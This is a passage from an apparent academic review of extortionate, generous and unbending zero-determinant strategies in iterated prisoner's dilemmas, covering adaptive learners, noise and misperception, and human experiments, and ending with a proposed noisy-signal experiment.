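Learners can also get stuck in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma if X's strategy doesn't enforce a line. In one example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, X played (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015). About 61% of starting strategies led Y to always defect and earn 1.06, although always cooperating would have earned 2.57. Under misperception, an X who misjudges its own error rate usually enforces no exact line outside donation games, so the theorem no longer guarantees that Y will learn to cooperate.

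A learner's own implementation errors help it avoid getting stuck at a lower payoff than it could get. Mirani and McAvoy let the learner, Y, sometimes do the opposite of what it intended, and tested 1,000 strategies for X in each of three games, with 500 starting points for each. Every learner eventually reached its highest possible payoff, though some spent a long time near a lower one. Y's mistakes make every outcome occur now and then, so Y keeps learning what each one leads to.

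If Y defects after every signal, it defects even when it misreads X's action, so it never learns how X would respond to cooperation. Y can learn this from implementation errors, which sometimes make it cooperate by accident, but misperception only makes the payoffs harder to learn from.

### When the extortioner has to adapt

So far only Y has adapted. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, let the extortioner adapt instead and look for a fixed strategy for Y that makes extortion unprofitable. They call Y's strategy unbending if an extortioner earns less whenever it raises its slope and neither player's payoff depends on the scaling number φ. An extortioner that wants to earn more must then lower its slope towards 1, where the two players earn the same.

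Every ZD strategy with a slope above 1 and a baseline above P is unbending, including the generous ones. When both players use ZD strategies, each enforces a line, and their payoffs lie where the two lines cross. If X extorts with slope χ and Y is generous with slope 3 in the example game, X earns 2χ/(3χ − 1). X's payoff is 0.75 at χ = 3 and 0.68 at χ = 15, and it approaches 1 as χ approaches 1. When X demands a larger share, Y cooperates less, and X loses more than it gains.

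The same reasoning carries over to misperception, since both players can still enforce lines. Let κ_X and κ_Y be the two baselines and χ_Y Y's slope. X then earns

κ_X + χ(χ_Y − 1)(κ_Y − κ_X)/(χχ_Y − 1).

If Y has the higher baseline, this falls as χ rises. At an error rate of 0.1, the strategy nearest to extortion at slope 3 earns 0.66 against the one nearest to generosity, which earns 0.34.

However, X cannot reduce its slope to 1 under noise. The lowest slope it can enforce is that of tit-for-tat, which earns X 0.76 and Y 0.67. If X can choose any strategy, it does better by cooperating unconditionally, which earns it 0.89. X is then the learner in the earlier theorem, and it learns to cooperate because Y's near-generous strategy holds their payoffs to a fixed line.

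Other unbending strategies depend more on accurate observation. One class has the form (1, q2, 0, q4), so Y always cooperates after mutual cooperation and always defects after exploiting X. It includes (1, 0.5217, 0, 0.1205), which computer optimization produced for play against a wide range of opponents. No strategy of this form remains exactly unbending when players misperceive actions, for the same reason that generous strategies don't remain exactly generous.

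Even without errors, these strategies don't always teach the other player to cooperate. In the companion paper *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, Chen and Fu (2023) studied a learner X who responds only to Y's last move in a donation game. They proved that X earns most by always returning cooperation if the benefit is at least 1.62 times the cost (the golden ratio), but X may not learn to do this. Suppose that in the example game Y plays one of their unbending strategies, (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4), and X never cooperates after a defection. If X starts by returning less than 20% of Y's cooperative moves, small improvements lead it to constant defection, which earns 0.64. If it starts above 20%, they lead it to return every cooperative move, which earns 1.

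Generous and intermediate ZD strategies do not have this problem, because X's payoff rises steadily with its willingness to cooperate. X ends up cooperating unconditionally against an intermediate strategy, but against an exactly generous one it only has to answer cooperation with cooperation every time. Exact generosity is impossible under misperception, so every near-generous player is intermediate. Chen and Fu state that reversing a small share of intended moves only slightly reduces cooperation between two unbending players of the kinds they recommend, and they leave perception errors to later work.

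When an extortioner meets an unbending player, the one who learns thus gives in to the one who stays committed. Chen and Fu also let both players learn at different speeds, in a model without misperception. Unbending players could still enforce fairness while learning quickly, as long as they kept some of their resistance to extortion.

### Two learners

When both players learn selfishly, they usually fail to reach mutual cooperation. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, paired learners in a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Each learner started with a random memory-one strategy, tried small random changes and kept those that raised its own payoff. Of 100,000 simulated pairs without observation errors, about 6% reached mutual cooperation and most ended in mutual defection.

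McAvoy and colleagues compared this rule with a rule that has two goals. The learner usually keeps changes that raise the players' combined payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. Most pairs with even one such learner ended up cooperating, even if the other player was selfish. Starting from mutual defection, the learner first cooperates a little because this raises the combined payoff. It then finds a conditional strategy that makes cooperation profitable for its partner, who learns to cooperate too.

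A learner needs to care about both fairness and the combined payoff. One who cared only about fairness reached equal but low payoffs, and one who cared only about the combined payoff was exploited. McAvoy and colleagues also let the learning rules compete in a population. Selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 opportunities to adjust their strategies. After about 60 opportunities, players using the fairness-minded rule earned more whatever the others did.

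Misperception would complicate this rule, which requires each player to judge how much the other earns. Suppose both players always cooperate in the example game, but X misreads 10% of Y's moves without knowing it. X would conclude that Y cooperates in only 90% of rounds and earns 0.2 more per round than X. A concern for fairness could then lead X to defect against a fair partner. If X knew its error rate, it could correct this estimate over a long game, but not after only a few rounds.

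### Larger groups of learners

A committed player has less influence when it faces several learners. In *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025) studied firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, where the price falls as total production rises. They constructed a ZD strategy that always earns its user the average of its rivals' profits. In simulations, this strategy led a single learning rival to restrict production and collude, but not two learning rivals. Cooperation between firms harms consumers here because it raises the price.

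Learners can still reach cooperation without any committed player if they learn at different speeds. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 players who each play against everyone in the group. A strategy consists of p, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. At every step, each player changes p and q in the direction that raises their own average payoff fastest.

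As in the two-player game, cooperating more raises a player's payoff only if a co-player's reciprocity, p − q, is greater than the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit. Wolfe and Plotkin set the cost at half the benefit, so the threshold was 0.5.

When all players learned at the same rate, the population ended in constant defection. When their rates varied widely around the same average, it settled near generous tit-for-tat, with almost full cooperation. In both cases the players first became unforgiving, because most of the initial strategies reciprocated too little to make cooperation worthwhile. Slow learners kept their high reciprocity through this phase, and the others then learned that cooperating with them was worthwhile.

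The final strategy forgives about half of all defections, which makes it an equalizer in this game. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that cooperation can't recover after a disturbance if learning rates are uniform. This fits Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that equalizers granting the full reward are unstable when strategies change in small steps. Variation in learning rates lets the population recover.

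Wolfe and Plotkin keep p and q between 0.001 and 0.999, which can represent a small rate of implementation errors, but their players never misread a move. If players independently misread moves at rate η, their effective reciprocity, p − q, would be multiplied by 1 − 2η. At an error rate of 0.1, p − q would have to exceed 0.625 instead of 0.5 for cooperation to be advantageous. Only 7% of randomly chosen strategies meet that requirement, compared with 12.5% without errors, and none do above an error rate of 0.25. Misperception should therefore make it harder for such a population to start cooperating, though only simulations could show how much variation in learning rates would offset this effect.

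Randomness in the learning process itself can instead increase cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin cite work by Barfuss and Meylahn on reinforcement learners, who repeat actions that have been rewarded. Random fluctuations in these learners' experiences increased cooperation among players with memory-one strategies. Such fluctuations can move learners away from mutual defection, whereas a constant rate of misreading also weakens the reward for cooperating after they have left it.

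## What do people do when extorted, or when they cannot see clearly?

A learner who only wants a higher payoff ends up cooperating with an extortioner, but people often refuse to. People also become more lenient when they know that some apparent defections are errors. No published experiment appears to study both reactions together. People see every move correctly in the extortion experiments, and the noise experiments don't include an opponent programmed to enforce a payoff line.

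### Extortion by a computer

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) paired 60 students in Germany with computer programs for 60 rounds each. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing against a program. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing. Each program used an exactly extortionate or exactly generous strategy with a slope of 3 or 1.5. At slope 3, the extortioner opened with defection and then played (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0), while the generous program opened with cooperation and then played (1, 0.182, 1, 0.364).

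The extortioners outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs did:

| Program | Students | Program's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate, slope 3 | 16 | €0.192 |
| Extortionate, slope 1.5 | 14 | €0.208 |
| Generous, slope 1.5 | 14 | €0.235 |
| Generous, slope 3 | 16 | €0.237 |

The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs and in 67.7% with generous ones. Money doesn't explain this gap, because the students had slightly more to gain by cooperating with the extortionate programs. At slope 3, always cooperating instead of always defecting would earn a student €0.091 more per round with an extortionate program and €0.077 more with a generous one.

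Students' cooperation with generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Their cooperation with extortioners rose only from 30% to 40%, which could be chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as costly punishment. Against the steeper extortioner, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often lost €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029. They note that this ratio of 2.6 is typical of experiments in which people pay to punish others. But with a slope of 3, the program loses about three times as much as the student whatever the student's reasons for defecting, so the ratio is not evidence of a wish to punish.

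More than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. They also tended to copy the program they were playing, cooperating 81.1% of the time after it had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected. Someone who cooperated at these two rates against every program would, in the long run, cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortioners and 63% with the generous programs. Copying alone would therefore produce three quarters of the observed gap, even in people who never noticed that they were being extorted.

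The generous programs were also easier to learn from. Hilbe and colleagues regard the strategies as equally complex, but a generous program always cooperated after the student had cooperated. The steeper extortioner did so only 54% or 69% of the time, depending on its own last move, and it never cooperated after mutual defection. A student stuck in mutual defection had to cooperate first and earn nothing in that round, with little better than an even chance that the program would cooperate in the next.

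### Why a second experiment favoured extortion

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people needed more time or more information. The study used the two programs with slope 3 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which have the same proportions as the euro amounts. Its 256 students in China played about 60 or about 500 rounds. Half knew their opponent was a fixed computer program, and the rest knew only that they had a fixed opponent. Each combination of program, length and information had 32 students.

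Extortion earned more than generosity only when the game was long and students knew about the program. Under those conditions, the extortioner averaged 2.943 per round and the generous program averaged 2.263. Students cooperated about equally with both, in 68.4% of rounds with the extortioner and 64.5% with the generous program. Their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.127, more than it could have earned from mutual cooperation.

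The generous program did about as well in both experiments. At ten cents per point, the slope-3 generous program earned 2.37 points in Germany, close to the 2.263 in China. The extortioner earned 1.92 in Germany and 2.943 in China. The two experiments therefore differ mainly in how people treated the extortioner.

Neither a long game nor knowing that the opponent was a program was enough on its own to make people give in to extortion. When students didn't know they faced a program, their cooperation with the extortioner fell over the 500 rounds, and the generous strategy earned more than the extortionate one. In the short game with students who did know, neither strategy had a clear advantage.

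This pattern suggests that students resisted partly because they thought they were dealing with a person. They may have minded unfairness less from a machine, or seen no point in punishing a program that would not change. Wang and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, and ask whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the same way.

### People as extortioners

People rarely succeed at extorting each other unless something protects or rewards the extortioner. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had 51 pairs of students play 49 rounds with the same euro payoffs. Fifteen pairs played without a bonus. In 18 pairs, one player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and in the other 18, either player could.

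Players cooperated in 55% of rounds and averaged €0.231 without the bonus, compared with 35% and €0.19 in both versions with it. The bonus was worth slightly more than an average player earned from all 49 rounds. Players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players in pairs without a bonus, but they earned more once the bonus was added. Their partners sometimes defected in protest, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative in the last 19 rounds.

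Becks and Milinski acknowledge that this behaviour was not extortion in the strict sense. Their way of selecting players also weakens the evidence. They looked for extortioners among players who had finished at least 10% ahead, and for generous players among those who had finished behind. Players chosen this way will partly resemble extortioners and generous players whatever strategies they used. The experiment is better evidence that a reward for winning makes people less cooperative, and that those who are ahead don't easily give in.

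Power over the other player can have a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), one player in each group could replace a partner. Of 29 such players, 13 behaved extortionately. They earned 27.1 cents per round, while the others earned 22.1. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016) describes similar behaviour in elected representatives, who got other groups to make up for what their own group held back.

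Extortion also depends on what the other player can observe. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) uses a trust game in which only one of the two roles allows extortion. A player in that role can cooperate just often enough to keep partners cooperating. Each player met a new partner in every round. Some partners saw only what the player had done in the previous round, while others saw how often the player had cooperated so far.

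When partners saw the full cooperation rate, 10 of 29 players earned more than mutual cooperation would have given them. When the players instead chose a fixed probability of cooperating and a computer played for them, 17 of 29 did. None of the 27 players whose partners saw only the last move earned more than mutual cooperation would have given them with either method. A long record lets a partner accept an occasional defection without accepting constant defection. The records in this experiment were accurate, but a player also needs a long record to tell deliberate defections from errors.

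### How people play when some moves or signals are wrong

Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. In most games, the computer reversed one intended move in eight, so the errors were in implementation rather than perception. Players were told when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one.

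In the study by Fudenberg and colleagues, errors made people slower to punish. In games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, players cooperated 63–77% of the time in the round after their partner's first defection, against 13–42% in similar games without errors. About 65% of players used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with 28% without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before they retaliated. Few used win-stay lose-shift, even in games where it was an equilibrium. A later project that re-ran economics experiments successfully replicated the study.

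When the benefit of cooperating was four times the cost, players cooperated in 78% of rounds when the computer reversed no moves, 82% when it reversed one in sixteen, and 59% when it reversed one in eight. The lower error rate therefore did not visibly reduce cooperation.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, studied misperception. Their 206 subjects in New York played games that had a 10% chance of ending after each round. In the first group, players saw each other's moves correctly. In the second, signals of the moves were wrong 10% of the time, and both players saw both signals. In the third, each player saw only their own signal of the other's move, as in the model of Hao and colleagues. Each player's payoff depended on their own move and signal, and expected payoffs were the same in all three groups.

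Noisy private signals did not reduce cooperation compared with correct signals, which is surprising because private signals make it much harder to coordinate on punishing and forgiving. In the last four games, players cooperated in 46% of rounds when they saw moves correctly, 58% when signals were noisy and public, and 46% when they were noisy and private. After cooperating and receiving a bad signal, players cooperated again 41% of the time if signals were always correct, 55% if they were noisy and public, and 47% if they were noisy and private.

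Aoyagi and colleagues also estimated which strategies from a fixed list best explained the choices. Under private signals, about 27% of players always defected. Another 20% seemed to keep a running score that rose with each good signal and fell with each bad one, and to defect when the score was negative. These players used more information than any memory-one strategy does. About half of all players used a strategy that didn't always punish the first bad signal, compared with a third when players saw each other's moves correctly.

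Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether correlated errors help people cooperate. Each player's move produced a public signal that was wrong 20% of the time. In one group, the two signals always matched if both players had made the same move, so different signals proved that one player had cooperated and the other had defected. In the other group, errors were independent. Full cooperation was possible in equilibrium in the first group, but the second had no comparable cooperative equilibrium.

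More than half of the players with correlated signals used them to detect defection and punish it more accurately, yet they did not cooperate more overall. Most of those players permanently stopped cooperating once the signals differed, whereas players with independent errors gave each other the benefit of the doubt.

### Do people forgive as much as the theory requires?

In a generous tit-for-tat equilibrium, players must retaliate less when they see more accurately. *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2019) tested this prediction with 224 students in Tokyo. Private signals were wrong 10% of the time for half of them and 30% of the time for the other half. A player who cooperated lost 10 points and gave the other player 55, and each round had a 29/30 chance of being followed by another. Each student played five games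 with different partners.

They measured retaliation as the drop in a player's cooperation rate after a bad signal compared with a good one:

| | 10% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall cooperation | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Observed retaliation | 0.365 | 0.289 |
| Retaliation in equilibrium | 0.235 | 0.470 |

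The theory requires retaliation to double when the error rate rises from 10% to 30%, but it fell slightly. The evidence is strong that retaliation did not rise as predicted. It is weaker for the fall itself, because averaging each person's behaviour first, so that very cooperative people don't dominate the figures for good signals, gives a drop from 0.297 to 0.247 that could be chance.

If partners reacted as the table shows, a player who gave up 10 points to cooperate got back about 15.5 points on average at the lower error rate, but only 6.1 at the higher one. Cooperating therefore earned more than defecting only at the lower error rate. Yet students at the higher error rate still cooperated in most rounds.

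Kayaba and colleagues also estimated individual strategies. At the lower error rate, 52.6% of students used generous tit-for-tat strategies that responded to signals, compared with 58.5% at the higher one. Only 13.1% and 4.6% of all students, respectively, used a version that retaliated by roughly the equilibrium amount. At the higher error rate, 64.2% of students used strategies that retaliated too little or not at all.

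The estimated share of generous tit-for-tat players depends on which strategies researchers include. Aoyagi and colleagues included no strategies that forgive at random, and they found more players with long memories. Kayaba and colleagues included both strategies that forgive at random and strategies with longer memories. They estimated that 37.5% of students used longer-memory strategies at the lower error rate and 21.0% at the higher one. The difference between the shares of the two kinds was not statistically clear at either error rate.

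The experiment in New York provides similar evidence on retaliation. In equilibrium, retaliation should have been 0.292 with correct observation and 0.365 with private signals, but Aoyagi and colleagues observed 0.354 and 0.295, respectively. In the second round alone, retaliation was higher with private signals, so this result depends on which rounds they counted.

Money alone cannot explain the pattern. Aoyagi and colleagues report that Matsushima and Toyama found it in an earlier experiment and attributed it to the psychological costs of cooperating and defecting. Matsushima's 2019 theory, the companion to the Tokyo experiment, develops the idea with players who value reciprocity and sometimes choose naively, without weighing the consequences. A player who mixes cooperation and defection must find the two about equally attractive. At an error rate of 30%, players had a monetary incentive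 to defect, so a reluctance to betray a partner who might be cooperating would have to offset it. At 10%, the incentive was to cooperate, and an urge to get even would have to offset that. In both cases, naive choices weaken the link between signals and actions.

This account fits the data, but Matsushima designed it to close the gap between theory and experiment, so the same data can't test it. A simpler form of reciprocity would also produce a difference in the observed direction. Given how often students cooperated, the partner had cooperated in 98% of cases after a good signal at the lower error rate and 78% at the higher one. After a bad signal, the partner had still cooperated in 38% and 39% of cases, respectively. The signal thus changed the chance that the partner had cooperated by 60 percentage points at the lower error rate and 39 at the higher one. People who return what their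 partner probably did will therefore retaliate less when signals are less accurate, whereas the equilibrium requires them to retaliate more.

Because the Tokyo game was a donation game, the students' responses to the last signal also correspond to a payoff line. If we treat the average response as a single strategy and ignore discounting, students with 10% errors enforced a slope of about 9 and a baseline 84% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which makes them near-generous on average. The slope is rough, because averaging by person raises it to about 17. With 30% errors, the average response was too weak to reward cooperation, and the slope was negative.

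### Putting an extortioner into a noisy game

Wang and colleagues, citing Hao and colleagues, say future experiments should test random errors, among other conditions. Such an experiment could keep Wang and colleagues' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the expected payoffs and pair people with a program. Each player would privately see a signal of the other's move that is wrong 10% of the time. People would know the error rate, and their payoffs would depend only on their own move and signal, as in the New York experiment.

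At this error rate and a slope of 3, the program's closest strategy to extortion is (0.849, 0, 0.660, 0), with a baseline of 1.44, and its closest strategy to generosity is (1, 0, 0.956, 0.178), with a baseline of 2.44. A person who always cooperated would earn 2.15 against the first and 2.69 against the second, compared with 1.91 and 3 without errors. The program couldn't enforce a slope of 3 at a 20% error rate, where the smallest enforceable slope is 4.3.

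A comparison group would see every move correctly and face programs that react to real moves with the same effective probabilities. For the near-extortioner these are (0.764, 0.085, 0.594, 0.066). The programs would then behave the same way in both groups, and any difference in human cooperation would come from what people see. This group's payoffs would also need to vary at random to the same extent, a method Aoyagi and colleagues have already used.

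Noise would make the two programs harder to tell apart. Without errors, a person who always cooperates sees the exact extortioner defect in 36% of rounds and never sees the generous program defect. With errors, the near-extortioner would produce bad signals in 33% of rounds and the near-generous program in 18%. A person could still notice this difference within 60 rounds by keeping count, but not by reacting only to the latest signal.

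The table shows roughly how much each program would earn, based on existing data. The predictions assume that people react only to the latest signal, at the average rates from Hilbe and colleagues or from the Tokyo group with 10% errors. The first row uses the exact strategies, and the others use the nearest ones under noise.

| Human cooperation after a good and a bad signal | Error rate | Extortionate program earns | Generous program earns |
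|---|---|---|---|
| 81% and 22% (Hilbe and colleagues) | 0 | 2.07 | 2.41 |
| 81% and 22% (Hilbe and colleagues) | 0.1 | 2.25 | 2.32 |
| 92% and 56% (Kayaba and colleagues) | 0.1 | 3.06 | 2.89 |

The first row is close to the 1.92 and 2.37 that the slope-3 programs earned in Germany. If people reacted to noisy signals as the students in Germany reacted to real moves, generosity would lose most of its advantage. If they became as lenient as the students in Tokyo, extortion would earn more, because people would excuse many deliberate defections as errors. The Tokyo game rewarded cooperation more than this one does, so its rates are probably too high. The experiment would therefore have to measure how far people extend their leniency towards honest mistakes to an opponent who exploits it. It should also run for 500 rounds and vary whether people know they face a program, because even when people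 saw every move correctly, they gave in to extortion only in games that long and against an opponent they knew was a program.
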